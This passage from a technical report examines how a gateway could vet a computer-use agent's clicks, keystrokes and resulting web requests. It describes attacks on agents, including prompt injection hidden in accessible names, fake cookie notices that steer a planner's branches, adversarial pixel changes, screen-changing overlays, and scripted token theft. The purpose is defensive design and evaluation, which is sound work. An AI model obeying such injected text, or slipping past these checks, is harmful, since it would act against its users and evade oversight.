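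*ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected training data for agents, found that even macOS System Settings and several other built-in utilities draw controls that don't appear in the accessibility tree. Its researchers had to recover them from screenshots with an image-recognition program. This matters for a gateway because an agent might use a settings panel to grant an application access to the camera or to private files.

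Some controls are missing only temporarily. Wang and colleagues explain that a program may add the items in a long list to the tree only when it draws them on screen. They also describe a task in which a value the agent had typed didn't appear in the accessibility data, so the agent had to take a screenshot to confirm it.

### When the label and the code disagree

A control's name can be clear but wrong about what the control does. The developer writes the name separately from the code that runs, and the computer doesn't check that they match. In a 2014 talk, Apple told developers that "AppKit is not psychic", meaning that its toolkit for building Mac interfaces can't tell what a custom button does, so the developer has to supply the label. If a shop later adds one-click payment, its "Continue" button may start to place orders without a change of name.

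The code can also be hard to find. When someone clicks a button on a web page, the browser first runs the button's own click scripts and then, normally, those of each element that contains it. Many sites put one script on a large container to handle every button inside. The button then has no script of its own, so it seems to do nothing if a gateway examines only the element under the cursor. Debugging tools can also list the scripts on the containing elements, but these may lead the gateway to a single function that handles "Continue", "Save for later" and everything else on the page, in code that the shop has compressed until it is nearly unreadable.

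On an untrusted page, the mismatch may be deliberate. ARIA, a set of attributes for describing web pages to screen readers, lets a page's author replace a control's role and name. A malicious shop could display a button with the words "Place order" and give it the accessible name "View details". A gateway that relied on the tree would record the button as "View details". Comparing the name with the text in the screenshot would expose this trick. If the gateway passes names to a language model, an attacker could also put a prompt injection in a name, where no one would see it on the screen.

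Most incorrect ARIA is probably accidental. According to Agiledrop, home pages now contain an average of 133 ARIA attributes, six times as many as in 2019. Pages that use ARIA average 59.1 errors, compared with 42 on pages without it. Pages with ARIA also tend to be more complex, so the attributes are not necessarily the cause. Still, a gateway will handle many pages whose roles and states are wrong by mistake.

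The gateway can put more trust in properties that the browser itself acts on. If no script intervenes, clicking a link opens the address in the record, and clicking a submit button sends the form to the form's recorded address, even if the page gives the button a misleading name. But a script can cancel the browser's normal response and send a different request.

Wang and colleagues point out that even after a program presses a button through AT-SPI, the accessibility interface used on Linux, the reply confirms only that the action was invoked, not that anything changed as a result.

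### Comparing labels with program code

Security researchers were looking for mismatches between labels and code on Android long before computer-use agents existed. In *AsDroid* (2014), Huang, Zhang and colleagues searched for apps that did things their interface gave no reason to expect, such as sending a text message when the user pressed an unrelated button. Malware could use these messages to run up the user's phone bill.

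AsDroid analysed an app's code, without running it, to find operations such as sending a text message, making a phone call, contacting a web server or installing software. It traced each operation back through the program to the function that started it, often the one that ran when the user pressed a control. It then compared the operation with the text on that control. Sending a text message would match a button labelled "Send SMS" but not one labelled "Next level".

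Huang and colleagues tested AsDroid on 182 apps they had picked because the apps' permissions looked suspicious. It reported hidden behaviour in 113 of them, but 28 of those reports were false alarms, and it missed another 11 cases. AsDroid was therefore useful for choosing apps to investigate, but about a quarter of its reports were wrong, so it would have been a poor basis for blocking apps automatically.

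AsDroid depended on text, but many buttons have only an icon. *DeepIntent* (2019), by Xi, Yang and colleagues, used both icons and text. Program analysis first linked each control to the permissions that its code used, such as access to the camera or the user's location. A neural network then learned which permissions normally go with particular icons and the words around them. If a control's code used a permission that was unusual for its icon and nearby text, DeepIntent gave it a high outlier score. For example, a button with a camera icon would get a high score if its code read the user's contacts.

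The researchers trained DeepIntent's network on 80% of 9,891 benign apps, then tested it on the remaining benign apps and 16,262 malicious ones. They measured the results by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen mismatched control receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5. DeepIntent reached 0.87 on the benign test apps and 0.88 on the malicious ones.

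Both tools need the app's code, which is easy to get on Android because an app arrives as a package that an analyst can take apart before anyone uses it. A gateway could store the results of a similar analysis for each control in the installed programs. On a website, however, the browser receives the page's scripts but not the code on the shop's server. Analysing the scripts behind "Continue" would show that the button contacts the shop, but not whether the shop then calculates a total or charges the customer's card.

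## How can a gateway tell what a keystroke will do?

A keyboard event contains only a key or some text, without the position that comes with a click. Its effect depends on the focus, which is the window and control that currently receive keyboard input. In a browser, keyboard events normally go to the element that has the focus, according to the W3C web standard *Keyboard Events*. If no element has the focus, they go to the body of the page, according to a definition that Kacmarcik (2015) reproduces.

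An earlier click or Tab press usually sets the focus, so the typing event alone doesn't show where the text will go. A screenshot may not show it either, because the blinking text cursor may be invisible at the moment of capture. Querying the software is more reliable. In a browser, the activeElement property gives the focused element, and the accessibility systems on Windows and macOS have equivalents.

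### Enter, Ctrl+Enter and ordinary text

Suppose the invented shop page has a large box for delivery instructions and a one-line field for a discount code. Pressing Enter starts a new line in the large box but usually submits the form from the one-line field. hidde.blog's *Form events when submitting with keyboard* explains that the browser submits the form by clicking its first submit button. If that button is "Continue", pressing Enter after the discount code has the same effect as clicking at (892, 639), which buys the shoes if the customer has one-click payment.

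The default button may not be visible. In WHATWG's *HTMLForms*, a 2012 mailing-list discussion, the editor of the HTML standard confirmed that the default is always the first submit button in the form, whatever the page's styling, so a gateway has to look for it in the DOM. However, according to the standard, as quoted by Lopez, Enter does nothing if the default button is disabled, or if the form has no submit button and more than one ordinary text field.

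In a dialog, Enter normally presses the default button. On the desktop, this button may have a thicker border or a different colour, as a developer notes in a WebKit bug report. If the dialog asks whether to delete 300 files, the effect of Enter depends on whether the default is "Delete" or "Cancel".

For forms and dialogs, the gateway can translate Enter into the click it will cause. It finds the default button, builds the same record it would for a mouse click, and applies the same rules. This doesn't always work, because a page's script can give Enter another meaning. In many chat programs, Enter sends the message even though the focus is in a large text box.

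Shortcuts vary between applications too. Ctrl+Enter inserts a page break in Microsoft Word but sends the open message in Gmail. A list of permitted shortcuts therefore has to be specific to each application or, in a browser, to each website, since Gmail and an online word processor may be open in neighbouring tabs.

Ordinary text can also be a command. "rm -r photos" is harmless in a note, but in a Linux terminal it deletes the folder called "photos" once someone presses Enter. Some programs act on a single keystroke, without Enter. In Gmail, if keyboard shortcuts are turned on and the focus is on the message list, "e" archives the selected conversation and "#" deletes it.

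### What the gateway must record

To interpret a keyboard event, a gateway needs four pieces of information:

| Information | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Focused application, and the website if it is a browser | Ctrl+Enter may insert a page break or send an email |
| Focused control | Enter may start a new line or submit a form |
| Selection | One typed letter may replace a word or a whole document |
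| Held modifier keys, such as Ctrl and Shift | "s" may type a letter or, with Ctrl, save a file |

Modifier keys also change mouse actions. OpenAI's tool lets the model list keys to hold during a click, for example Ctrl to open a link in a new tab or Shift to extend a selection. Some of OpenAI's sample code releases each key afterwards even if the command to press it failed, because the key may have gone down anyway. A key that stays down could do damage by turning later typing into shortcuts. In a browser on Windows, typing "was" with Ctrl stuck down would close the current tab, select everything in the next one and open a dialog for saving it.

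The focus can also move while the agent is typing a string. A browser test in the source code on Searchfox has fields whose scripts move the focus to another field as soon as a key goes down. Websites use the same technique for one-time codes, where each digit has its own box. The gateway therefore can't assume that the whole string will go into the control that had the focus at the start.

A typed string and the Enter that follows it need separate checks. Before Enter, the agent can usually still delete the text. Enter acts on everything in the field, which may be more than the agent has just typed. If "rm -r " is left over on a terminal's command line and the agent types "photos", the typed text looks harmless, but the complete command deletes a folder. In an email program, Enter may accept a suggested recipient whose address the agent never typed. The gateway should therefore read the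 whole field again before it allows Enter.

A single typing event can contain both text and an Enter keypress. One of OpenAI's desktop samples passes the model's text to a typing program as one string, so a line break in the text would act as Enter. A gateway has to split the string at each line break and check the pieces in order. It should also split at tab characters, which may move the focus to the next field.

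### When typing already sends the text

Typing may have an effect outside the computer even if the agent doesn't press Enter. OpenAI tells developers to ask the user before the agent types sensitive data into a web form, because "Typing sensitive data into a form counts as transmission." Its definition of sensitive data includes contact details, medical information and passwords. By contrast, *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of web actions with risk labels, gives "typing a review without submitting it" as an example of a safe action and classifies posting the review as high-risk.

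The two positions differ partly because a product review is less private than a medical history. But the safe label also depends on the assumption that text stays on the user's computer until someone submits it, which researchers have tested.

The best-known test is *Leaky Forms* (Senol, Acar and colleagues, 2022). In May and June 2021, the researchers' automated browser visited the 100,000 most popular websites, once from Frankfurt and once from New York. On each site it looked for an email field, following up to ten links if necessary. It typed a unique address at a humanlike speed and pressed Tab to leave the field, but never submitted the form. The researchers then searched the outgoing network traffic for the address, including encoded, compressed and hashed versions (a hash is a scrambled form that still identifies the address).

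Senol and colleagues found that the address reached a tracking company on 1,844 sites when they visited from the EU and on 2,950 when they visited from the US. Those are about 3% and 5% of the sites where the browser could fill in an address. Some trackers received it one character at a time.

For a gateway, it matters that the address left the computer, whether or not a tracker received it. When every recipient is counted, including the website itself, the figures rise to 4,395 sites when visited from the EU and 5,518 from the US, very roughly one in twelve and one in ten of the sites where an address was filled in. Some of these sites had an ordinary reason to send it, such as checking whether a username was available.

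Over the next six weeks, 88 sites sent 290 emails to addresses that the researchers had typed but never submitted. Most offered a discount or invited the recipient back to the site. The researchers also found trackers collecting passwords on 52 sites, apparently by accident. Yandex, whose session-recording tool was responsible for 50 of these cases, released a fix after the researchers reported the problem.

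The crawl is now more than five years old, and some of the websites stopped the practice when they heard about it, but later measurements show that it continues. Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Every Keystroke You Make*, tested 15,000 sites drawn from the top million, again without submitting any forms. On 3.18% of them, a third party's script listened for key presses and sent what it captured to a server outside the site. Scripts that read forms by other means collected input on 14.5%. The two studies chose their sites and counted collection differently, so their percentages don't show a trend.

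Munir and colleagues typed general text as well as email addresses, and general text is closer to an unsubmitted review. The scripts that listened for keys sent this text to third parties on 2.09% of the sites. A draft review would probably not reach these companies on the great majority of sites, but the agent can't tell from the screen which sites are the exceptions.

The risk is much higher on some kinds of site. Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, examined 105 US websites that collect personal details from people looking for health insurance and sell those details to insurers and agents. Many of these sites use TrustedForm or LeadiD, services that record how a visitor fills in a form so that a company can later prove the visitor agreed to receive calls. TrustedForm captured email addresses, phone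 numbers and health conditions before the form was submitted on 59 of the sites, and LeadiD did so on 53. TrustedForm's owner told Senol and colleagues that it marks data from abandoned forms for deletion within 72 hours and doesn't share it.

An agent that visits many sites will probably encounter this kind of collection. In *Exposed*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) combined the June 2022 browsing records of about 1,130 US adults with automated scans of the sites they visited. They found that 84.9% of these people had visited at least one site that sends off keystrokes typed into its forms, although such sites made up only about 4% of an average person's visits.

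Text that a page doesn't send during typing may be sent by a later click. On 17 sites in the EU crawl, Facebook's tracking script sent a hashed email address although the automated browser had not clicked a submit button. Senol and colleagues believe that the script treated clicks on unrelated buttons as submissions. Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2025), in *Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal*, confirmed that clicks on other buttons and links can trigger this script, now called Meta Pixel. They found it on 28.2% of 40,150 websites, and 62.3% of those installations were set to collect form data. The 62.3% figure describes settings and doesn't show how often the script sends data before a form is submitted. If an agent types an email address and then clicks "Back" because the user has changed their mind, the click could send the address to Meta.

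### Autosave and live search

Many applications normally send text as the user types. An online word processor saves a document every few seconds, and anyone who shares the document may see each word as it appears. A webmail program usually stores unsent drafts on its server. A shared document has no later "submit" step for a gateway to catch, so the gateway has to check the text before the agent types it.

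Live search works similarly. On one forum, Munir and colleagues saw Google's custom search box send text to Google as soon as they typed it, to fetch suggestions. Typing elsewhere on the page did not trigger this. Algolia, another search provider, received text from search fields on 170 of the sites in their sample. Zheng and colleagues classify using a site's search bar as safe, which is reasonable for a search like "running shoes" but less so for a patient's name.

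The evidence supports OpenAI's rule for private information, since a gateway can't recall text once a site has sent it. The safe label is reasonable for a review that the user intends to publish anyway. The gateway therefore needs to consider what the text contains and who could receive it, as well as whether the agent has pressed "Submit".

OpenAI's rule probably doesn't add many questions, even though it counts a delivery address as sensitive. A user who wants the form submitted would often have to approve that step anyway, and OpenAI allows one confirmation to cover several imminent actions if they are well defined. The main change is that the gateway has to ask earlier. If the model returns a batch that clicks on a field, types a phone number and presses Enter, the gateway has to stop before the typing.

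A browser that blocks trackers would reduce leaks. Senol and colleagues point to the Brave browser and the uBlock Origin extension, which block requests to known trackers. When they tried ten of the leaking sites in Safari and Firefox, the browsers' built-in protections did not stop the addresses from leaking. Blocking trackers also does not stop autosave or collection by the website itself.

### OpenAI's three-input keyboard policy

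A gateway can avoid most of these uncertainties by allowing very few inputs. In a practice exercise from OpenAI, an agent using a small Linux desktop has to replace the contents of a text editor with the note "Dispatch #1042: ready for pickup" and save the file. The driver, the program that carries out the agent's actions, focuses the editor before every action. It refuses any input except that exact note, Select All and Save.

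This settles in advance nearly everything a gateway would otherwise have to determine. The keys go to a known application, the text can't contain an unexpected command, and both shortcuts have known effects in this editor. There is no Enter key to submit anything. An agent deceived by a prompt injection could do little more harm than typing the same note twice. The desktop is also cut off from the internet and contains none of the user's files or passwords.

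The sample then reads the saved file to check that it contains the note, rather than relying on the agent's report or a screenshot. The version in which a model chooses the actions does not start if the note is already there, because a file left over from an earlier run would make a failed attempt look successful.

However, focusing the editor doesn't fully determine where the keys will go. A search box or warning dialog opened by the editor might receive them instead. A person watching the desktop can also type into it, and OpenAI asks users to wait until the command has finished.

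The policy is also useless for almost any other task. The agent can't change the dispatch number, correct a spelling mistake or answer a dialog. The developer has to know the text and shortcuts beforehand, so a fixed script can do the job. The first part of OpenAI's exercise runs the same steps without a model.

A gateway for the shop page could allow a little more. It might let the agent type the user's delivery details into matching fields, treat Enter as a click on the form's default button, and block all other shortcuts. It would also block typing whenever it couldn't identify the focused control. This policy could handle many ordinary forms, but it would help little in a terminal, where the agent has to compose new commands and almost any string might be one.

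## How can a gateway make sure that the click it checked is the click that lands?

When a gateway approves a click at (892, 639), it has checked the page as it looked when the application took the screenshot. The click lands several seconds later on whatever is then at those coordinates. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because something a program checks can change before the program uses it.

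### How long the gap lasts

Most of the gap between the screenshot and the action is the time the model takes to choose the action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average gap of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds in Android agents.

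The gateway's own check adds to this. In the invented timeline below, the customer has one-click payment. The shop's page first shows every customer a "Continue" button, then changes the label to "Place order" once it has loaded this customer's payment settings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The application takes a screenshot, in which the button says "Continue" |
| 3 s | The page changes the label to "Place order" |
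| 4 s | The agent proposes a click at (892, 639) |
| 11 s | A visual critic finishes checking the screenshot from 0 s and approves the click |
| 11.1 s | The click lands on "Place order" |

The agent's 4 seconds are about what Xu measured on a test page with a "Place Order" button, and the critic's 7 seconds are roughly what HiViG added to each step. A gateway that applies rules to the button's record needs a fraction of a second. One that asks the user may wait a minute for an answer, so it has to check the page again after the user approves. Qian and colleagues found that forced delays for reasoning, a common safety measure in phone agents, gave attackers more time to change the screen.

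The change can happen without an attacker. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an advertisement on the Forbes home page that loads late and covers part of the area a reader would click. Qian and colleagues show a phone agent's tap, meant for the "send" button, landing on an incoming call. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to screen evidence that was nonexistent, stale or not tied to the live target. Not all of these were timing problems. In one program, the screenshot showed the target but not which window would receive the click.

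### Why batches make it worse

OpenAI's older preview tool returned one action per call. The current tool returns a list called actions[], and OpenAI tells developers to run every action in order and take the next screenshot only after the batch has finished. Batching reduces the number of model calls, but the later actions are based on a screenshot that the earlier ones may have made out of date.

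Suppose the shop page has a sale banner 40 pixels high at the top. The agent returns a batch of two clicks, one to close the banner and one on "Save for later" at (892, 602). Both look harmless in the screenshot. But closing the banner moves the rest of the page up by 40 pixels, so the "Continue" button, which spanned y = 619 to 659, now spans 579 to 619, and the second click lands on it. A faster model wouldn't prevent this, because the first click in the batch moves the button.

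A gateway can look at the page between actions without sending anything to the model. A screenshot took about 0.05 seconds in Xu's setup. If the page has changed unexpectedly, the gateway can drop the remaining actions, return the current screenshot and tell the model which actions ran.

The gateway shouldn't end the batch at every change, though, because typing text or opening a menu is supposed to change the screen. It needs a list of expected effects. For example, typing may change the focused field, and clicking a checkbox may change that checkbox. Any other change ends the batch. This requires an extra model call each time a page reacts unexpectedly, and it misses changes that resemble the expected ones.

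OpenClaw, an agent program that can control a Mac, avoids the problem by accepting only one action per call and returning a new screenshot after each input. It also types text one character at a time, so if the user pauses or disables computer control, it doesn't type the rest of the string. Because each action needs its own model call, a form that requires five actions would take at least 20 seconds to fill in at 4 seconds per call.

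### What browsers did about clickjacking

People can also be wrong about what they are clicking. In clickjacking, which got its name in 2008, an attacker's web page puts a disguised or invisible control where the visitor intends to click. The control often belonged to another website that the attacker's page had loaded in a frame.

The main defence lets a website stop other sites from embedding its pages. Microsoft introduced a setting for this, X-Frame-Options, with Internet Explorer 8 in 2009. A newer rule, frame-ancestors, lets a site list the pages that may embed it. Both protect agents as well as people, since the browser enforces them whoever is clicking. But some controls, such as a payment company's card form, have to appear on other sites. Since 2019, Chrome has let an embedded page detect whether something is covering it, so it can ignore clicks while it is covered.

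Another defence is to disable a dialog's buttons briefly when it appears. Firefox does this for about a second on some security dialogs, so that a person who was about to click has time to notice the dialog. The delay does little for an agent working from a screenshot that is 4 seconds old, because the agent won't look again before its click arrives, and by then the button may be enabled. Xu points out that people see the screen continuously and can react to sudden changes, while an agent sees only separate screenshots.

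### Comparing the page before the click

A gateway can look at the screen when the agent doesn't. A simple first step is to give every screenshot an identifier and require each click to include it. OpenClaw does this, and it also rejects a click if the display's size or arrangement has changed. The gateway can then tell which image the agent was using. But OpenClaw's guide warns that the identifier is "not a freshness guarantee", because an app can change what it displays after the capture.

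The next step is to repeat the hit test just before the click and compare the element it finds with the one that was there at the time of the screenshot. The gateway doesn't know in advance where the agent will click, so it has to save the page's structure along with each screenshot. Saving the structure can take most of a second, as it sometimes did with Tactile.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, has a check of this kind in its code for browser agents. The browser keeps the content the agent last observed in each tab and compares it with the live page immediately before an action. The action follows the check without a break, so the page cannot change in between.

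A repeated hit test misses the change in the timeline if the page keeps the same button and only replaces its label. The gateway can detect this with a fingerprint, a short record of properties that should stay the same between the check and the click. For the "Continue" button, the gateway could reuse the record it builds for its rules as the fingerprint. The new label would change the fingerprint, so the gateway would stop the click.

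Comparing fingerprints takes little time, but someone has to decide what they should cover. If the fingerprint covers only the button, the gateway won't detect a rise in the delivery price. If it covers the whole page, the gateway could block every click because a countdown clock keeps changing.

The gateway can also press the element instead of clicking the point. In the batch with the sale banner, it would look up (892, 602) in the saved page, find "Save for later" and press that link wherever it had moved. If the link had disappeared, the press would normally fail instead of landing on something else. This works only for controls in the DOM or accessibility tree. A press may also reach a button behind a warning dialog that a person would have to answer first.

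The table shows how these defences would handle three changes on the shop page. The last row is a method Jiang and colleagues tested.

| Defence | The page moves by 40 pixels | The same button becomes "Place order" | The delivery price rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot identifier | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Repeated hit test | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Fingerprint of the button | Caught | Caught | Missed |
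| Pressing the element | Right control pressed | Missed | Missed |
| Log of every page change | Caught | Caught | Caught |

All five would miss a change that happens only on the shop's server. If the last pair of shoes sells or the price rises without the page updating, the two versions of the page are identical.

### How the defences performed

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. All ten failed when a price or another value changed during planning, or when a login code or similar step expired. The seven that clicked on coordinates also failed when controls moved or something covered them, but the three that acted on page elements did not. One of the seven, Midscene, could read the page's structure but failed in these cases because it still clicked on coordinates.

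The researchers then added a defence to OpenAI's sample agent. While the agent was planning, the browser logged changes to the page's elements, text and layout. Just before each action, the system checked the log and, if it contained any changes, cancelled the action and alerted the user. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the defence and in none with it, even though the researchers ran each case ten times. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions had no measurable effect.

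The defence added less than 0.05 seconds per step. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, because they were separate commands. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers let an outside program submit a click that happens only if a condition holds, such as that the target still has the same name. Another proposal is to let the program briefly freeze part of the page.

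But every test case contained a harmful change, so a system that stops at any change was likely to do well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving parts can cause needless pauses. If a page's advertisements refresh every 3 seconds and the agent takes 4 seconds to plan, the system could block every click.

Xu's defence compares pixels and windows, so it also works outside the browser. It makes three checks before a click:

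1. It compares a 160 by 160 pixel patch around the target with the same patch in the earlier screenshot. It stops the click if their structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, is below 0.92.
2. It compares the rest of the screen, and stops the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
3. It looks for new windows whose titles contain words such as "security" or "warning".

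The checks took less than 0.1 seconds altogether. They stopped the click in all 180 trials in which a malicious program put a window or notice on the screen after the screenshot. But 135 of those trials used a kind of attack that had redirected only 22% of clicks when there was no defence. The other 45 used a kind that had redirected every click. Xu also assumes that the malicious program is already running on the user's desktop, where it could probably do harm without the agent's help.

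The defence raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. It stopped only 1 of 45 attacks that changed a page's code without leaving a visible trace, and only because an unrelated animation set it off. Xu proposes adding a fingerprint of the DOM. A fingerprint that included the form's address would reveal a new destination, and a repeated hit test would reveal an invisible element covering the button.

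The thresholds could also let through important visible changes. On a 1440 by 900 screen, 0.2% is 2,592 pixels, or about 51 by 51. A new delivery price would change far fewer. Even a change from "Continue" to "Place order" might get through. A label 90 pixels wide and 20 high fills about 7% of the patch. If the label didn't match at all and the rest was identical, the similarity would still be roughly 0.93.

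### What to do when the page has changed

After finding a change, the gateway can send the agent a new screenshot and ask it to choose again. But this takes several more seconds, during which the page may change again. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, compared this with two alternatives. One was to keep the original action, and the other was to update only its position or text from the latest screenshot. These are some of their results for the model Qwen3.8-27B, in successful trials out of 100:

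| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again added a delay of up to 6.1 seconds, while an update typically took about a thousandth of a second. With the slowly drifting balloon, the extra delay turned a success into a failure. Asking the agent again should usually work on web pages, because they often change once and then settle, as when an advertisement finishes loading.

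An update is suitable if the fingerprint shows that the same control has merely moved, but not if "Continue" has become "Place order", because the agent might no longer choose to click the button. Chen and Wang found the same limitation in a trading task, where the agent had to make a new decision when the signal switched between buy and sell. Their updates were also specific to each task, so a gateway would need a more general way to recognise a moved control.

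### A planner that never sees the screen

Comparing two versions of a page doesn't help if the page was misleading from the start. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice has the same fingerprint at the time of the screenshot and at the time of the click. Foerster and colleagues try to limit the damage from such deception by separating the model that plans from the model that looks at the screen. Their system works like this:

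1. A planning model receives the user's task and a list of functions it can use. Before anything happens on the computer, it writes a complete program with branches for the situations it expects.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information, a separate vision model examines the screen and returns a description or the coordinates of a control.
3. A language model compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and reports whether it holds.
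4. The interpreter follows the corresponding branch and performs the action written there.

In one example, the user asks the agent to browse a database of natural products. The plan first checks whether the screen shows a website, an empty browser tab or the desktop. If a website is open, the plan deals with any cookie notice and tries the site's own search box before searching the wider web. Such plans have about 40 branches on average.

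Because the planner never reads the screen, a prompt injection on a web page can't add a step to the plan, such as sending an email. A gateway could also inspect the whole plan before it runs. But it would still have to work out what a planned click on "Continue" does, and the page could still change after the vision model finds the button but before the click lands.

An attacker can also deceive the vision model so that the system follows the wrong branch or clicks the wrong control. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their fake cookie notices work this way, because the plan already includes a step for dismissing cookie notices. More serious harm is harder to cause. To redirect a bank transfer, for example, an attacker would need a plan that already contains a transfer and would have to deceive the vision model consistently at least twice.

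The protection makes the agent less capable. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the OSWorld tasks that the benchmark can score automatically, with a limit of 15 steps per task. With an isolated planner and Claude as the vision model, the system solved 62 of those 109 (57%) if a task counted as solved when any of five plans worked, and 31 (28%) with a single plan. The single-plan result is more relevant to a gateway on a live computer, where a failed attempt may already have sent a message or changed a file.

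A smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, scored 24.4% with one ordinary attempt and about 22% with one attempt using the isolated planner. With three attempts, the isolated system scored 29.0%. Better planners may reduce the loss from isolation. On a set of 17 tasks, the system solved 12 with GPT-5 as the planner and between 4 and 10 with eight other models, all from 2025.

### Checking the vision model

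Foerster and colleagues added two checks to catch branch steering. In the first, another model compares the vision model's answer with the DOM, which can reveal that a supposed cookie button is inside an advertisement. In the second, a vision model from a different company examines the screenshot and judges whether the original answer makes sense.

The DOM check flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used fake cookie notices, and the second model flagged 5 of 10. The researchers tested each check on a different version of the attack, so these results don't show which is better. Over five attempts at each of 17 harmless tasks, the DOM check raised a false alarm on 4 tasks and the second model on 3. In nearly all the false alarms, the check flagged a genuine cookie notice as fake. The DOM check also flagged a spreadsheet cell as a malicious overlay.

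Both checks failed against a more sophisticated attack, in which small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the vision model choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason for it. The checks also raised model fees for the 17 tasks from $5.40 with the isolated planner alone to $11.57 with the DOM check and $18.37 with the second model.

Foerster and colleagues suggest a simpler restriction that may help in some cases. Plans would search for specific types of control, such as buttons, instead of anything on the screen that matches a description. Some of the fake notices failed because the plan had asked for a button and the advertisement was only an image with a link. The restriction wouldn't stop an advertiser who can use real buttons.

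## Can a gateway judge the request or system call instead of the click?

A gateway can also let the click reach the page and check what the browser tries to send as a result. When an agent clicks "Continue", the browser sends the shop a request over HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to communicate. The shop can't create an order until it receives the request, which the gateway can still block.

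Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a Chrome extension, on this principle. In their example from GitLab, a site where programmers store code, a POST request to the site's "ssh_keys" address adds a key that gives its holder access to the user's code, whichever button triggered the request.

Checking the request avoids many of the problems with checking the click. The button's position and label don't matter, and neither do changes to the page after the screenshot. Pressing Enter in the discount field normally produces the same request as clicking "Continue". If a script cancels the form's normal submission and sends something else, the gateway checks what the script sends.

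### A $50 limit on Amazon

The address of a request doesn't always make clear what the request does. CeLLMate therefore looks it up in an agent sitemap, a list that maps a website's HTTP requests to named operations. Meng and colleagues want websites to publish these lists themselves, and they compare the work to writing documentation for an API. Their example for Amazon includes these entries:

| Request | Operation |
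|---|---|
| GET /gp/cart/view.html | ViewCart |
| POST /cart | UpdateCart |
| POST /checkout/p/…/spc/place-order | PlaceOrder |

A policy allows an operation, denies it or sets a condition. Suppose a user asks an agent to check out on Amazon if the total is no more than $50. CeLLMate works as follows:

1. Before the task begins, a language model reads the user's request and chooses from a list of ready-made policies for Amazon. It picks one that allows ViewCart and one that allows PlaceOrder up to a maximum amount, which it sets to 50.
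2. A dialog shows these policies to the user, who can change them before approving them. They then stay fixed for the whole task.
3. While the agent is on the checkout page, a script reads the order total from the DOM and passes it to the extension.
4. When the agent clicks the order button, the extension intercepts the request, finds it under PlaceOrder and compares the total with the limit. It lets a $49 order through and blocks a $51 one.

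CeLLMate has to read the total from the page because Amazon's order request doesn't include it. The checkout page disappears before the browser sends the request, so the extension keeps a copy of the total and updates it whenever the page changes.

The copy can be out of date. If the agent changes the quantity of a $30 item from one to two and orders immediately, the extension may compare the old total with the limit and let a $60 order through. Amazon prevents this by disabling the checkout button until the new total appears. For other sites, Meng and colleagues put a small program between the agent and the browser to slow down rapid changes. They consider this a temporary measure, because a general solution needs the website's cooperation.

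The price limit alone would also let the agent place two orders of $49. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count the PlaceOrder requests and allow only one.

The sitemap entry also has to specify where the total is. In the Amazon example, the total is on the fourth line of the order summary, so the extension might read the wrong amount if Amazon added a line for gift cards. Developers could avoid this by giving the total a permanent label in the page's code.

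A policy can enforce "do not buy anything" without knowing the total, by denying PlaceOrder. But on the invented shop page, "Continue" may send the same request for all twenty customers. The shop's developers know that this request places an order for anyone with one-click payment. They could say so in the sitemap and include the customer's payment setting in the page for the gateway to read. An outsider who wrote the sitemap by watching requests might see only the review page and name the operation "ReviewOrder".

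CeLLMate can also stop some leaks that occur during typing, because it blocks requests to domains that the policy doesn't list. But the website's developers supply the list of extra domains their pages need, and the example list for Amazon includes the company's advertising domain.

### Tests of ceLLMate

CeLLMate can protect the user only if the language model chooses suitable policies. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 209 tasks involving shopping, travel and software-hosting sites. Each model chose exactly the right policies in more than 94% of the tasks in every category. The models had more trouble filling in values such as a maximum price. On 32 shopping tasks that required such values, the models got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases.

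The language model receives only the user's request and the available policies, so a web page can't influence its choice. Some of its mistakes stop the agent from finishing, as when a model allowed the agent to create a list but not to rename it. Other mistakes grant a permission that the task doesn't need. When a task involved adding a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, a model chose the policy for adding items to the shopping cart. The user can correct this in the dialog if they notice it.

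The researchers tested CeLLMate's enforcement on two tasks from WASP, in which the user wants to comment on a GitLab issue or upvote it. The models they tried resisted most of WASP's prompt injections, so the researchers wrote 12 scripts that imitate an agent under an attacker's complete control. The attacks included deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's key. CeLLMate blocked all 12, but each needed an operation that the policy didn't allow. The experiment didn't test attacks that misuse a permitted operation, such as posting an abusive comment.

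ceLLMate adds little delay. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, and 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries, 10.1% longer with 200 and 15% longer with 300. The largest sitemap added about 0.2 seconds per page, while a model often takes several seconds to choose an action.

### Permissions that change during a task

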